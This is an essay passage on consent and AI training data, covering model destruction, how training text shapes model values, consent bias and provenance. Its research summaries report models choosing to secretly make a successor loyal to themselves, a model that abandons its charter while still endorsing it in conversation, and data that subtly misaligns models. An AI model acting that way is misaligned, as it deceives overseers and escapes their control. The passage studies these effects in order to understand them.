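The Lacks family's case shows that respect doesn't always require destroying the material. The family did not get rid of the cells, but they gained recognition, a say over the genome and some money. The Havasupai wanted their blood back and got it in the settlement. It would be a mistake to decide for the victims whether using the material or destroying it is the respectful choice.

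Most people in training data are alive and could tell a developer what they want. Their claim on a finished model is strongest when the model can still identify or imitate them, for example by revealing a man's diagnosis or copying an actor's voice. Someone whose cake recipe disappeared among trillions of other words can reasonably ask to be left out of the next model, but it is much harder to see how destroying the current one would help her.

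### Refused later or never asked

The distinction in European trial law is a useful guide. If an actor gave informed consent to a voice model and then changes her mind, the company did nothing wrong by training the model. It should stop collecting her recordings, leave them out of new models, and otherwise keep to the agreement. Like the choirs, she needed to ask for any deletion date before signing.

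The man on the forum never agreed to anything, so he isn't bound by any agreement. The developer should delete his post, filter the model's answers immediately and try unlearning, but it should not tell him that this has erased everything. It should also give him a date by which it will retire the model, and confirm that the replacement was not trained on his post. This would cost a large developer that replaces its models regularly very little, and it would give him most of what retraining could.

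A regulator should order a company to destroy a face recognition model that it built mainly from photos it had no right to use. Nearly all the arguments favor this, because so much of the training data was improper, the model can still identify the people in the photos, and the company could start again with people who agree.

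## Does the source of training data shape the values a model absorbs?

The source of training data could affect a model's values in three ways. The content of the data could change the attitudes the model expresses. Consent rules could change whose writing is included. Taking writing without permission could itself teach the model to disregard consent. These claims need different evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others. "Values" here means patterns in a model's outputs and choices, whether or not any conviction lies behind them.

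### Changing what a model reads

Earlier studies mostly put opinion-poll questions to finished models, which can't show where an answer came from. A better test is to train several models that differ only in their data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the text to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of artificial news stories, lectures and science fiction in which AI systems face difficult choices and behave well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

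The researchers then gave each model thousands of choices between two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to itself. A "misaligned" choice goes against what the developers intend. Before post-training, the models made misaligned choices this often:

| Training text | Situations like those in the artificial documents | Other situations |
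|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in situations they didn't describe, where the bad examples made no difference. Adding good examples also helped much more than removing discussion of AI. These were small models, each trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. But the models differed only in their training text about AI, so this is good evidence that such text affects how a model behaves.

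### State media and political opinions

Similar evidence exists for politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on Chinese documents. Some copies got news articles scripted by the Chinese government, some got other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and some got ordinary Chinese web text. All then went through standard post-training in English.

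After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted news or web text also pushed answers in that direction, but less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web text answered yes, as the original had. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that China is a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

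Waight and colleagues report that human judges found commercial models' answers about Chinese politics more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. These results are consistent with state media influencing the models, but they don't prove it, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government. The experiment with Llama 2 makes it more likely that state media is responsible.

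Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for a connection between training data and political views in three families of open models trained mostly on English. In samples of the training data, they found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. They then compared the data's positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was already strong before post-training.

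That number is less impressive than it looks because the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96. A model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. With only eight issues, the study can't show which texts produced which opinions, and Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

Opinion tests are also sensitive to wording. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), swapping one politically loaded term for another shifted the answers of all seven open models in the main analysis, and sometimes reversed them. Ceron and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the models 72 versions of each statement.

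### How much does post-training override?

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, much of the difference remained after all four models received the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct in later training.

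In other experiments, the effects of reading were much more fragile. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a shipping business in which a model assigns ships to routes. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then showed it 8,192 example decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the fair and profitable choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favor profit over fairness, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

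In conversation, that model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who asked the model only about its values would have missed the change in its conduct.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that training data's effect on a model's values can fade even if later training doesn't contradict it. They trained a model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first model had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The first model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

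Post-training can also introduce opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion while training them on example conversations. One dataset, of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, quickly made a Llama model more neutral about immigration, probably because the older chatbot tended to avoid taking sides. Another dataset made the same model more supportive of immigration. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed little, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, this training changed the model's positions too.

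These results are reasonably consistent if pretraining matters most where later training gives no guidance. Most of the post-training conversations that Tice and colleagues used were not about safety, and those that were dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or abusive material, not with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The 164 shipping examples, by contrast, directly contradicted the charter. The amount of added text probably matters too, since Tice and colleagues added at least a hundred times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

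If that is right, the people who wrote the text on the web have the most influence on questions that nobody at the company thought to cover. On other questions, the company can usually get the behaviour it wants by demonstrating it, though the model doesn't always apply a demonstration to new situations. Baines and colleagues found that their largest model followed a rule only 53% of the time when the rule had been described to it but didn't appear in the example decisions.

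### What refusals do to the mix

Because training data affects the values a model absorbs, it matters whose writing is withheld. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents, 100 of them written by members of a religious minority. If 40% of the minority's writing is withheld and 10% of everyone else's, the developer keeps 60 documents from the minority and 810 from other people. The minority's share falls by almost a third, from 10% to about 6.9% (60/870), although the whole collection shrinks by only 13%.

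If a group supplies a fraction *g* of the text and refuses consent for a fraction *r* of it, while everyone else refuses for a fraction *q* of theirs, the group's new share is *g*(1 − *r*)/[*g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*)]. The share changes only if the two refusal rates differ, however high they are. There is good reason to expect a difference, because groups with a history of mistreatment have more reason to distrust whoever is asking, as the Indian Health Service warned about emergency trials.

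A developer could restore the minority's 10% share by using each of the 60 remaining documents one and a half times as often. But this only gives more weight to the people who agreed. If the members who refused are more devout, the model will be trained more heavily on the less devout members' views, and the 10% share will make the minority seem more fairly represented than it is.

### Measured consent bias in medical records

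Medical researchers have measured how relying on consent skews data, because hospitals have some information about patients who don't consent. *REPRESENT* describes more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland in one year, of whom 64% did not consent to research on their data. Those who consented were older and better off, and more likely to be Swiss and to speak the dominant language. They were also more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease, and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. Research that relies on this consent will therefore reveal less about some of the patients whose care most needs study.

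Refusal is often much rarer. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review, found an average consent rate of 84% when patients had to opt in. Only one study reported a rate for opt-out (96.8%), so the two can't be compared with confidence.

People who don't consent also include both those who refuse and those who never reply. *Ethical issues in implementation research* compares two earlier studies of access to family doctors' records:

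| | Agreed | Refused | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| American study | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| British study | 61% | 7% | 32% |

The consent rates are similar, but if patients who didn't reply also didn't opt out, an opt-out system would let researchers use 93% of the British records and only 75% of the American ones. Opt-out can therefore reduce the bias caused by missing replies, but it can't remove the bias caused by refusals, which should be respected. In a randomised comparison for a study of angina, more patients came to the clinic under opt-out, and they were in poorer health, so opt-in had apparently missed some of the sicker patients.

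Refusals could bias training data more than hospital data, because the refusals measured across the web mostly come from website owners and the companies that host their sites. One company's decision can remove thousands of people at once. Developers also usually know less than a hospital about who is missing, so they may be unable to correct the bias.

Consent rules can also favour people who want to influence the model. A government that publishes propaganda has no reason to refuse its use in training. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, the highest share among the languages the paper singles out. If owners withheld 40% of the other Uyghur text and none of the state media, that share would rise to about 26.5%.

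### Models trained on licensed and public-domain text

A developer can avoid individual refusals by using only text that is free to use, but this also changes who is represented. *The Common Pile v0.1* draws on American government documents, patents, court decisions, open scientific papers, parliamentary debates, programmers' discussions and books published before 1929, so judges, officials, scientists and programmers are well represented. People who write mostly in family chats or on social networks rarely attach an open licence, so the collection includes little of their writing. Models trained on it matched early Llama models on tests of ability, but those tests didn't measure whether the models had the same attitudes.

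Public-domain text is also old. *Chronologic* (2026) explains that the supply of text peaks in the century before 1931, because American copyright has expired on works from that period. Several groups have trained models on this text and nothing later. Their sources can be narrow. In *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), 97.7% of the training text comes from books digitised from Harvard's library.

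The largest of these models seems to be talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they warn that the model reflects the culture and values of those texts and may offend people. They tried to keep modern influence out of post-training but did not fully succeed. They used a current model to judge talkie's answers, and after post-training an earlier version wrote in lists like a modern website.

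Talking to such a model can change what people think of its sources. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked to either talkie or a modern model and predicted its verdicts on questions such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her. Beforehand, both groups thought people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. After talking to talkie, participants lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The other group's rating barely changed, from 5.54 to 5.39.

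The participants may have corrected a rosy view of the past, but they may also have judged a whole generation by its published books and newspapers. Yakura and colleagues caution that a conversation with talkie can't establish what people of the time believed. A farm worker who never published anything contributed nothing to the training data, although readers may take the model's answers as hers. Nobody needs permission to use these texts, but the people who wrote them never agreed to have them used for training.

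### When outsiders describe a group

If members of a group withhold their writing, the model still writes about them, based on what it learned from everyone else. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the model produced a newspaper-style column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of antisemitic writing. The prompt invited that subject, so one sample is weak evidence of how often the model would do this unprompted. But much of what Jewish people in the region wrote about themselves was in Yiddish or Hebrew, so a Polish collection leaves it out.

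The group's members therefore lose control over their words if they agree to training, but if they refuse, other people's words about them have more influence on how the model describes the group. Those who refuse may be willing to accept that, but the descriptions will also affect members who agreed and children who had no say.

In medical research, a similar worry is a reason to waive consent, because leaving patients out of the data can lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. That argument is weaker for a chatbot because the harm from poor descriptions falls largely on the group itself, and its members are better placed than a developer to decide whether an accurate description is worth giving up their writing. A developer who overrides their refusal for the sake of "representation" would be using their interests as an excuse to ignore their decision.

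A group can soften the dilemma by supplying a smaller collection that it has chosen, under terms it accepts. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of well-chosen text can have more effect than removing bad text, though they studied descriptions of AI systems, not of people. A developer could also remove the most hostile accounts by outsiders, or train the model to disclose when its information about a community comes mainly from other people's writing.

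Developers should also be careful about how they check the result. *Chronologic* cites a review of more than 90 cultural datasets and tests, which focused on subjects such as food, kinship terms and etiquette. A model could answer questions like these well even if everything it learned about a people came from visitors' descriptions.

### Does taking without asking teach a model to take?

Pretraining does not teach a model to ignore people's wishes just because its developer ignored them when collecting the text. The program calculates the penalty from the words in a passage and the model's current weights. Whether the author agreed is not part of the calculation. If two developers train identical models on the same text in the same order, they will get the same model, even if one paid for every page and the other took them all without permission.

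A developer that asks authors for permission would end up with different text from one that doesn't, because some authors would refuse. The two developers' models might then have different values, but only because they were trained on different text.

The exception is a model that also learns how its training data was obtained. The web contains court rulings, news reports and authors' complaints about AI companies, so a model's training data may well include accounts of companies like its developer taking books without asking. Stories about AI systems affected models' conduct in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, so stories about how developers treat authors might too, though it is unclear in which direction. Many of those reports criticise the companies, and a model might learn from them that taking people's work is wrong.

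Researchers could test whether the source of training data shapes a model's values by training two models on the same pages and giving each some extra documents about where the pages came from. One model's documents would state that the authors had agreed to the use of their pages for training, and the other's that they had refused. If the second model then gave less weight to other people's refusals than the first did, that would be evidence that the source has an effect.

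Noh makes a related argument that training sets encode "whose knowledge counts" and that developers did not consult the artists and communities whose work they used. Noh fears that models will treat some cultures' assumptions as universal. That is a good reason to care about who is represented, but it doesn't show that a model absorbs the developer's disregard for permission. A better argument for a connection is that companies which ignore refusals when collecting data may also care less about consent when writing examples for post-training. A company's habits would then explain both the data collection and the examples, and the model would learn from the examples.

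Authors can object to the use of their work without relying on this claim. If taking their work wrongs them, it does so even if the resulting model carefully respects everyone else's consent.

### Provenance as a safety check

Developers have a separate safety reason to know where data came from. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a check of its content and still make a model misaligned. Since developers can't rely on reading the data alone, they should also know who made it and how it reached the collection. If a source later proves untrustworthy, they can use a good record to find what else came from it and which models were trained on it.

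Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in a public Chinese training collection to state-scripted or state-curated news. Only 12% of these came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread to other sites. A developer who blocked only the known government and news sites would therefore miss most of this material.

A country's laws sometimes shape the views in web text more than the site does. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports filtering Russian text by topic as well as by source. It argues that Russian law punishes people for expressing some views, so web pages on those subjects tend to repeat the official position even when private individuals wrote them. This is a reasonable precaution, but the developers have to decide which topics to filter, and they could remove honest writing by Russians.

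Provenance is also different from consent, because permission to use material doesn't show that it is safe to train on. The Chinese government would probably be happy for developers to train on its articles, and a criminal might give permission for a dataset designed to do harm. Still, a developer who asks for permission has to find out who owns the material, which provides some of the records needed for a safety check.

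### Do contributors get a say in a model's values?

If people's writing helps form a model's attitudes, perhaps they should have some say in what those attitudes are. The argument is strongest for people who contributed a lot and had no choice. A model may answer millions of questions about religion, family or politics in ways that depend partly on the writing it was trained on. The company that trained it then decides which of those tendencies to strengthen and which to suppress. It seems unfair for the company to decide this alone, especially when it uses a small community's language to build a product that will talk to that community's children.

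The opposite answer is that influencing a model's values doesn't give writers authority over them. A novelist may shape her readers' views on marriage, but she has no right to decide how they live. Many writers also disagree, so a model can't follow all of them. If each contributor's say depended on how much text they supplied, prolific propagandists would have more say than people who rarely write. Someone who has never posted anything would have none, even if a model helped decide whether she got a loan.

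That last problem seems a decisive reason not to give contributors a special vote on a model's general values. The people a model will affect have the best claim to shape how it treats others, whether or not they wrote anything. Consent assemblies can already include people who never uploaded any data. Contributors still have leverage to set conditions before they hand over their work, and those conditions may reasonably cover the model's conduct as well as payment. For example, a choir could refuse to let a model sing political slogans in its voice, and a language community could require a model to leave ceremonial stories to the community's elders.
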